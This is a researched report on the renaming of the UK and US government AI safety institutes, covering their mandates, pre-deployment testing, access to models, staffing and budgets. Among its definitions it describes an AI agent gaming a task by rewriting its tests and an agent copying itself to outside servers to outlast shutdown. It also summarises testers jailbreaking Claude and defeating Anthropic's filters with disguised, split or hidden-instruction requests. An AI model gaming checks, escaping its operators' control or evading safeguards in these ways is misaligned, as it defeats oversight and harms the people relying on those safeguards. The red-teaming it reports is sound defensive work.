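# What survived when government AI safety institutes became security and standards bodies

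## What were the AI safety institutes, and what did renaming them change on paper?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior and researches how to make them safer. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in early November 2023, and several other governments followed. The British and American institutes focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are best known for pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders test a model before its developer releases it, though neither institute can order a company to do anything.

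Both governments have since taken the word "safety" out of the name. In February 2025 the UK institute became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials, AISI. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What the testers look for

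Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system, such as when someone with no training in chemistry gets a chatbot to guide them through making a poison gas. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that can run programs and edit files by itself) told to repair a program until it passes its tests may rewrite the tests instead, even though nobody meant any harm. Loss of control is a more serious condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This would happen, for instance, if an agent copied itself to outside servers and kept running there after its operators had switched off the original.

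American officials now call the smaller events that could lead that way "control incidents." NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US center and two security agencies, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the limits its operator has set. An unauthorized payment or an unauthorized message to an outsider would count. An agent that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data would not, because somebody did instruct it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

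A capability test measures what an AI model can do when pushed. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, recently made one with the US center. The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found them right about half the time, with the best near 67 percent. The company wanted to learn about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than without it. The scores are only indirect evidence of uplift, since no novice takes part in the test. A model that refuses to answer reveals little of what it knows, so for tests of dangerous abilities developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST explained in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding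 Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful requests.

A propensity test measures what a model does unprompted. A tester might give an agent a dull bookkeeping job, leave an administrator's password in a nearby file without mentioning it, and record how often the agent uses the password. The results can differ from those of a test of what the model can do, since a model may be able to break into a computer network but never try, or may try without being able to.

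### The founding texts

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. In June the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. By September the group had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring researchers from universities and AI companies so that the government could test the newest models itself. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the taskforce permanent, as the AI Safety Institute, at the AI safety summit he held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

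The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the remit that month in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute was to test advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its tests were to cover abilities that could be used for good or harm, such as those in biology, chemistry and hacking. They were also to cover the security of the systems themselves, loss of control, and effects on society such as biased output and discrimination. The department said the institute would not be a regulator, and it still is not one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, describes it as lacking direct regulatory powers.

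In the United States, the impulse came from Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Much of the technical work it called for fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024), from the nonprofit research group IAPS, traces NIST's assignments to Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the order. In those sections, Biden asked for guidelines and tests for safe AI, ways to label and detect AI-made content, and work on international standards. He singled out cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas where AI capabilities could do harm.

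Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute, inside NIST, on 1 November 2023. It was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-made content, and to provide places where researchers could test emerging risks. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* credits Biden's order with the creation, but the order did not create an institute by name. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) is closer in saying that NIST established the institute following the order. President Donald Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, which ended the requirement that companies share safety data with the government. The institute stayed open because the order had not created it.

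The American institute also began with broader public participation than the British one. Broadband Breakfast counted more than 200 universities, companies and other partners in its work. Even so, the turn toward security started early. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research organization Data & Society, attended NIST's November 2023 workshop to launch the institute. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, recalls that NIST proposed a working group there on "Society and Technology", which later became one on "Safety & Security".

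### The renamings of 2025

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025, as he went to the Munich Security Conference. His department said the name reflected the institute's focus on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the institute would work more closely with defense scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. The department also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

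That last assurance is not quite right, because the founding paper listed biased output and discrimination among the things to test for, and the new remit dropped them. It is less clear whether it also dropped loss of control. The 2023 paper covered that risk separately, but Kyle's department gave only misuse risks as examples. Still, the announcement did not forbid work on loss of control, and a remit of serious risks with security implications is broad enough to include it.

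The American institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name and described an early draft of a press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Two days earlier, at an awards ceremony, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had talked of a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model and whether it was safe. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

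By 3 June, when Lutnick announced the change, "safety" had gone from the name. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". "Limited" is a strange word here, since NIST's standards for AI are voluntary and the institute had no power to hold back a model. The tasks he gave the US center were calmer than his statement. It was to:

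- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess the abilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
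- look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in);
- develop test methods and run tests with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

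Guidelines, voluntary agreements and tests of dangerous abilities all carried over, and Biden's order had already stressed cybersecurity and biosecurity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* therefore called the primary role "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Oduro read the same announcement as a departure, since the old institute was to advance the science of AI safety with academia and civil society, while the new one was to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government.

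MacKenzie is right about the testing, and Oduro is right about whom the center is for. The foreign tasks are the largest addition. The center's list no longer includes authenticating AI-made content or mentions academia or civil society. It doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control either, though whether it excludes them depends on how one reads "demonstrable". A strict reader could take the word to exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, while a generous one would take "such as" to mean that the three named risks are only examples.

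Seven weeks later the White House widened the mandate in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan gave the center the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and assigned it to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. It also gave the center a supporting role in a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), methods for controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. Interpretability and control are common subjects of misalignment research, so the plan returned to the center's official work some of what the June list had not named.

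*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a slide presentation by one official from a NIST laboratory and one from the center, quotes another of the plan's instructions, that NIST, "including CAISI", work with industry to bring AI into standards and response frameworks for incidents. NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the follow-up plans, which include voluntary principles for cases where highly capable agents act outside their intended task during training and evaluation. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents fits that description, so the center's published work again covered the danger that Lutnick did not name, now as part of incident response.

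Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan together are the center's working mandate. In May 2026, NIST announced that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to reflect both.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The third name followed from a change in the government's vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that he was replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to acknowledge the older terms. The newspaper describes the order as an attempt to improve public opinion of a technology that many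 Americans have come to dislike.

The new term means essentially what the old one did. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which adopts federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that researchers use "superintelligence" differently, for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The center's newest name could lead readers to think that it now studies such systems, but it still tests commercial models. The definition may change, because Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new one for Congress.

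Other agencies also treated the order as a change of wording. In November 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI office a "super intelligence" title and said its existing programs would continue uninterrupted. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) adds that Marine Corps guidance on the order leaves the rules on security, privacy and responsible use unchanged.

The center's task list supports this. NIST's current page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same six tasks as the June 2025 list, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other difference is that in 2025 the center was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on voluntary standards and on the American position in international standards, and the page now has only "NIST staff" in both places. This change seems minor.

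| Change | Kept | Added | Dropped or no longer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | Testing of frontier models; safety research | Criminal misuse team; closer ties with defense and security agencies | Bias; freedom of speech as a subject ruled out; loss of control missing from the examples |
| US, June 2025 | Guidelines; voluntary agreements; tests for cyber and biological risks | Assessment of foreign AI systems; opposition to foreign regulation | Authentication of AI-made content; academia and civil society as partners |
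| US, July 2025 (Action Plan) | The June tasks | Incident response; a part in research on interpretability and control; checks of Chinese models for censorship | Nothing from the June list |
| US, autumn 2026 | All six tasks of June 2025 | None | The Information Technology Laboratory as a named partner |

The exact date of the last renaming is harder to establish than those of the earlier ones, which came with ministers' statements. Announcing a new name for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have meant using the term "AI", which Trump had just told agencies not to do. NASA made the change in the same way, telling staff to switch terms at once without transitional language, Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

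The renaming almost certainly happened between 29 September and 12 October 2026. NIST last modified its general topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order. The center's new name was in use by 12 October, in a Reuters report that CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and the center used that name on the joint guidance of 16 October.

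On paper the center remains part of NIST, though press accounts differ. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", while FedScoop placed it at NIST. NIST (2025) stated in June 2025 that the center would continue to operate within NIST, the October 2026 guidance treats it as part of NIST, and its page is still on NIST's website. AP also reported that the head of the center's "parent institute" is its acting director, which is consistent with FedScoop's account. AP may have had in mind the center's recent dealings with the White House, to which AP says some officials now report informally.

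## How do government testers get models before release, and did that access survive?

Government testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, so they depend on voluntary agreements. Companies kept giving the UK institute and the US center access to models after both were renamed in 2025. The serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until the American testers had finished with them.

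### What happens in a test before release

The two bodies carried out joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. These tests are a good example of how the process works because the testers described their procedure in detail, though neither model is at the frontier today.

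Government testing before release starts with an agreement with the developer. Leading companies agreed to testing at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the UK institute, AISI, says it had tested a frontier model before its release by the time of the government's budget in early 2024. The American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST announced that it would give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements" to their models, working closely with the British testers.

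The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may differ from what the public will get. OpenAI handed over an early o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for release. This version also made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. In their joint report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better tuned for tool use might score higher on many tests. Missing protections help with testing capabilities but make it harder to judge the safeguards that customers will get. Unlike the Claude tests, the o1 tests did not cover safeguards.

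The testers had what they called a limited period of access to each model, and they expected users to discover techniques that they had missed. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 essay by the UK's AISI, explained how the institute hoped to use that time. It would start with quick automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results were worrying or surprising, staff would spend another one to two weeks on tests that need more manual work, tailoring their methods to the model, devising new attacks and bringing in some outside expertise. Several weeks of work by experts, perhaps with a study of uplift in human participants, would follow only after a large jump in ability or a worrying result at the second stage. The institute called this scheme its ideal and still a work in progress.

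What a test can reveal therefore depends largely on how long testers have the model. If a company hands a model over a week before launch, they have time for little beyond automated tests. The institute rated those tests low on accuracy and had low confidence that they bring out a model's full capabilities.

In 2024 the testers asked the models questions, had experts probe them, and attacked Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Their most elaborate tests ran the model as an agent. Software sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a command. The software ran the command in an isolated computer environment and added the result to the next message. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of turns. The American hacking tests used 40 puzzles from public competitions and allowed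 a model 100 messages per attempt.

In the report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described how they tried to give the model a fair chance. Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks, read the results by hand, and fixed any prompts or environments that were holding the model back before running the full set. The UK institute keeps practice and test tasks apart because tuning prompts on the tasks used for the final score would overstate the model's ability. With o1, faults remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and ran everything again. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read o1's transcripts and gave their opinions on how hard and realistic the puzzles were.

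The American testers gave o1 ten attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzles it solved at least once, a measure called Pass@10. They chose this measure because a user can often check whether an attempt worked and try again, so even an unreliable ability may be useful to an attacker. The model solved 35 percent of the puzzles on an average attempt and 45 percent within ten, so it failed all ten attempts at 22 of the 40 puzzles. Extra attempts would have helped much more if each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, because the chance of at least one success in ten would then be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

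The table gives the main scores from the o1 report and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary of the Claude tests. The last column shows the best score among the older models the testers ran for comparison.

| Model | Tester | Test | Score | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 40 public hacking puzzles | 32.5% | 35% |
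| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Improving machine learning models (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | US | 40 public hacking puzzles | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
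| o1 | UK | Hacking, "apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

Small gaps between scores mean little, because with only 40 puzzles the standard error on o1's 45 percent is about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as its lead over the best comparison model. The British scores also seem to depend on how the testers ran the models. In the Claude tests, the best of four models solved 36 percent of the apprentice-level challenges, while in the o1 tests the best of the same four solved 46 percent of what appears to be the same set. Either more attempts per task or better-built agents could explain the difference.

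The testers gave each developer their initial findings before launch. But NIST did not publish the Claude results until 19 November, four weeks after the model came out, and the UK institute did not publish its biology results.

A developer may ignore the testers' findings. In both reports, the testers wrote that nobody should take the results as an indication that a model was safe or appropriate for release. The UK institute's essay explained that the science was too young for outside testers to certify a system as safe. In the Claude tests, American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and British testers routinely got past them too. Anthropic released the model, and neither institute could have stopped it. The release was not necessarily reckless, since NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other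 AI systems and that companies have further ways to prevent misuse.

### The American agreements after the renaming

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the American and British testers. These accounts are the best evidence that access survived the renaming of the American institute in June.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers early versions of its classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers also got models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defenses. Anthropic shared internal documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and let the testers see the classifiers' scores directly,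 which helped them improve their attacks. During critical phases, the two sides were in touch every day.

With this access, the testers found several ways past the filters. Some harmful requests got through in disguise or split into harmless-looking pieces, and others got through because hidden instructions misled the filters. The testers also built an automated system that kept improving its own attacks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, restructured its safeguards because of another, and was still working on the results of the automated attacks when it published its account. The tests covered filters on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, released that August, so the work continued through the renaming.

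OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) likewise describes cooperation with both bodies under voluntary agreements. On 25 September, NIST (2025) confirmed that the US center had helped identify security issues in both companies' systems, and credited this work with "concrete security improvements". AISI welcomed the two accounts. But all four organizations had reasons to present the cooperation favorably. A company writing about its own weaknesses will naturally choose ones it has dealt with, so outsiders cannot tell how many findings the companies left unaddressed.

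In the months that followed, the center renegotiated the terms of its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By 5 May 2026 it had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who called the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding.

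All these agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST announced that they also support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. These evaluators give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that the center convenes. In 2024 NIST spoke of giving companies feedback on safety improvements. It now speaks of "voluntary product improvements" and of using the results to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition.

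Classified testing lets testers use highly sensitive information that they cannot put into an ordinary test. The UK institute explained in its 2024 essay that working out how an AI system could contribute to an attack often requires such information about methods and attackers. But secrecy also makes results harder to publish, even without the halt to public capability reports that Hsiao (2026) described in June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

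NIST said in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The preceding sentence covered tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so the total may include all of these. NIST named no models and did not say whether it had counted the center's evaluations of Chinese models, which need no agreement. The figure is decent evidence of a busy testing program, but it does not show how many American models the center evaluated before release.

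Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May, Reuters found that the link led to an error page, and later to the center's own site, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions, and no official explanation seems to have emerged since. Axios noted reports, a day before the announcement, that the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity and on clearing new models before release. The department may therefore have made the announcement too early, while the White House was still debating the policy. The removal could also have a routine cause, such as a mistake with the website.

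Either way, the removal is weak evidence that the agreements had collapsed. The same text was still online in June in a NIST email bulletin. That month President Trump went further, ordering a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The center is no longer the only office in Washington that deals with companies about early access. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, now has a visible role too. Around the end of October 2026, it refused to give key documents about the voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses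 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the office refused anyway. While those documents stay secret, outsiders will struggle to learn what the companies have promised or how much time the testers get.

### The dispute over British access

Britain has no major AI developer, so the UK institute depends mostly on models that American companies lend it. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without first giving it to the institute for testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

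Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, director of the UK institute, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade, and confirmed that no organization outside the United States had the model. He added that his staff were talking with Anthropic daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

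The reason for the decision is less certain. British officials told the Financial Times that it pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, ITPro reported. But on 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint. An unnamed senior administration official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

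*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic would not comment when Politico asked, nor would OpenAI when Bloomberg did, and neither outlet got an answer from the White House. Officials in both governments therefore supported the story, but only anonymously. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If that is right, Anthropic may have had little choice about Mythos 5.1.

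The claim of a standing policy is compatible with de Zoete's letter if American testers had already finished with GPT-6 Astra when the British tested it before its release. The reported request was for the Americans to go first, and it did not rule out British tests afterwards.

If the American review ends only a few days before launch, the UK institute, next in the queue, has no time even for its shortest round of tests, which takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so if the request covered those models, the time for testing them before release had already passed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

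There is a reasonable case for letting American testers go first. The administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that can find holes in government networks threatens those networks until someone fixes the holes, and each additional party with access makes a leak more likely.

But two teams with different tasks have a better chance of catching what one of them would miss. In the joint tests of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the best comparison model on the American hacking puzzles and above it on the British ones, though the differences were small and may partly be noise. An American review that delays the British one by two weeks does little harm if the launch is delayed too, but otherwise the developer doesn't get a second opinion in time to act on it.

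On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters relayed the report, which The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, and no named official seems to have confirmed either the request or its withdrawal.

The firmest official statement came from Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The Indian Express reported his announcement in October that the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not show that the White House had withdrawn its request to those two companies. Narayan did not name every model or say whether Google had supplied Argon before announcing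 it. He said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but also that a country which relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December 2026, when the UK institute published results of hacking tests on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Outside testers can hardly arrange that without the developer's help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute also plans to test other companies' models.

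The public evidence about Anthropic is thinner. No official or company seems to have named an unreleased Anthropic model the UK institute has received since missing Mythos 5.1. Still, the relationship has not broken down. The institute's leaders drew on data from Anthropic and OpenAI for a letter to the prime minister that became public on 30 November.

The two government bodies also kept working together. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's story, lists the US center among the technical authorities the institute has worked with. British access to American models now depends on Washington as well as the companies, and nothing on the public record would prevent the White House from making the same request again.

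### Models in use before their release

In the letter of 30 November, Inc. Russia reports, the UK institute's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before launch, and that some of these models may never go on sale. Governments could then learn about the most capable systems late or not at all. Companies' agreements with the institutes do not obviously solve this, since a planned launch is what usually triggers a test.

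The UK institute had written in October that risks were now emerging during development. It offered to work with companies on technical practices for managing these risks, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers involved. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Goodfire's staff will analyze models while OpenAI is training them. OpenAI linked the plan to the accord it signed at the White House in September, in which six companies promised independent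 assessments of their safety controls.

Neither government body has publicly described access to OpenAI's training on that scale. The closest precedent is Anthropic's 2025 statement that it had let American and British testers into its systems "at various stages of model development".

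## What happened to staff, leaders and budgets?

The layoffs of early 2025 largely spared the US center's testers. But the center lost two directors within about three months in 2026, and its yearly appropriation has stayed at $10 million since fiscal 2024. Over the same period the UK institute grew from dozens of employees to hundreds, and the British government gave it more money in both 2025 and 2026.

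### The layoffs of early 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. She had held the post for a year and overseen the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In a farewell post on LinkedIn, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST had lost its own director a few weeks earlier, when Laurie Locascio left to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards. Neither the institute nor its parent agency then had a permanent head, as Fortune (2025) noted.

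On 19 February, two weeks after Kelly left, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes the American semiconductor industry. They were probationary employees, whom the government can dismiss more easily because they started their jobs recently. The institute was only 15 months old, so most of its staff were probably in this group. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted", and that the administration had left its staff out of the previous week's AI summit in Paris. Fortune wrote the next day that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for".

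NIST had been preparing to lose about 15 percent of its roughly 3,400 employees, but on 3 March it fired 73 probationary employees, about 2 percent of its workforce. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none of the 73 were technical staff. At most 31 could therefore have worked at the institute, and none of them tested models, since that is technical work.

These numbers come from unnamed sources and cover only one round of firings, not resignations. Reports in February that the institute was about to close gave specialists good reason to look for other jobs. Axios noted that the private sector wants the same skills, so people who leave the government may not come back. The institute may therefore have lost more technical staff to the threat of closure than to the firings, but nobody seems to have published a count.

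### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he held the post for only four days.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a story for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reports that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

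MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also gives his ties to the company as the reason. Transformer attributes the removal only "in part" to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk to national security.

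The Post's explanation is probably right. It fits the timing, and the department's version doesn't contradict it, because the department never said why it changed its mind. But Burns's former employer was publicly known, so if the White House "realized" where he had worked only after he had started, Commerce probably chose him without consulting the president's staff.

A later report by The Information, relayed by CNA in October, supports this reading. In it, a White House official complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

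The episode also made the job harder to fill. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a few companies. If having worked at Anthropic disqualifies a candidate, the field shrinks considerably, and people from other companies may wonder whether their employer will be next to fall out with the administration.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall's earlier posts included assistant director for defense programs at the White House science office and acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months in the job.

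Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason and that a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment. A Commerce official then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which introduced him as "the next Director" and mentioned no end date.

The official's better argument for a planned exit was that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates to succeed Fall for several weeks. Raman took office only on 30 June, so he must have started the review almost at once, and the department probably knew by early July that Fall would leave. This does not show that it had planned his exit in April.

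Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director and kept his job as head of NIST. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the center still had none.

An acting director who also runs a large agency can keep a small office going, but he has little time to recruit for it or argue for it elsewhere in government. The center may also lose three more senior officials, whom The Information did not name. The White House planned to move them to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, but it is unclear whether they have moved. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described only an informal request to report to a White House office.

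### Who still does the technical work

In April 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five people to join the institute's leadership. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety and Adam Russell chief vision officer. Mara Campbell was to be chief of staff and, for the time being, run operations, while Rob Reich became a senior adviser and Mark Latonero took charge of international engagement.

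Christiano was the best known of them among AI researchers. He had led research at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the same problem. His appointment suggested that the institute took misalignment seriously, so whether he is still there is a fair indication of what survived.

Paul Christiano stayed through the renaming, but in a smaller role. In July 2026 Transformer still described him as head of AI safety and cited him as an example of the center's technical talent, which it said is widely considered among the strongest in Washington. But *Paul Christiano*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center and only a technical adviser to the US center.

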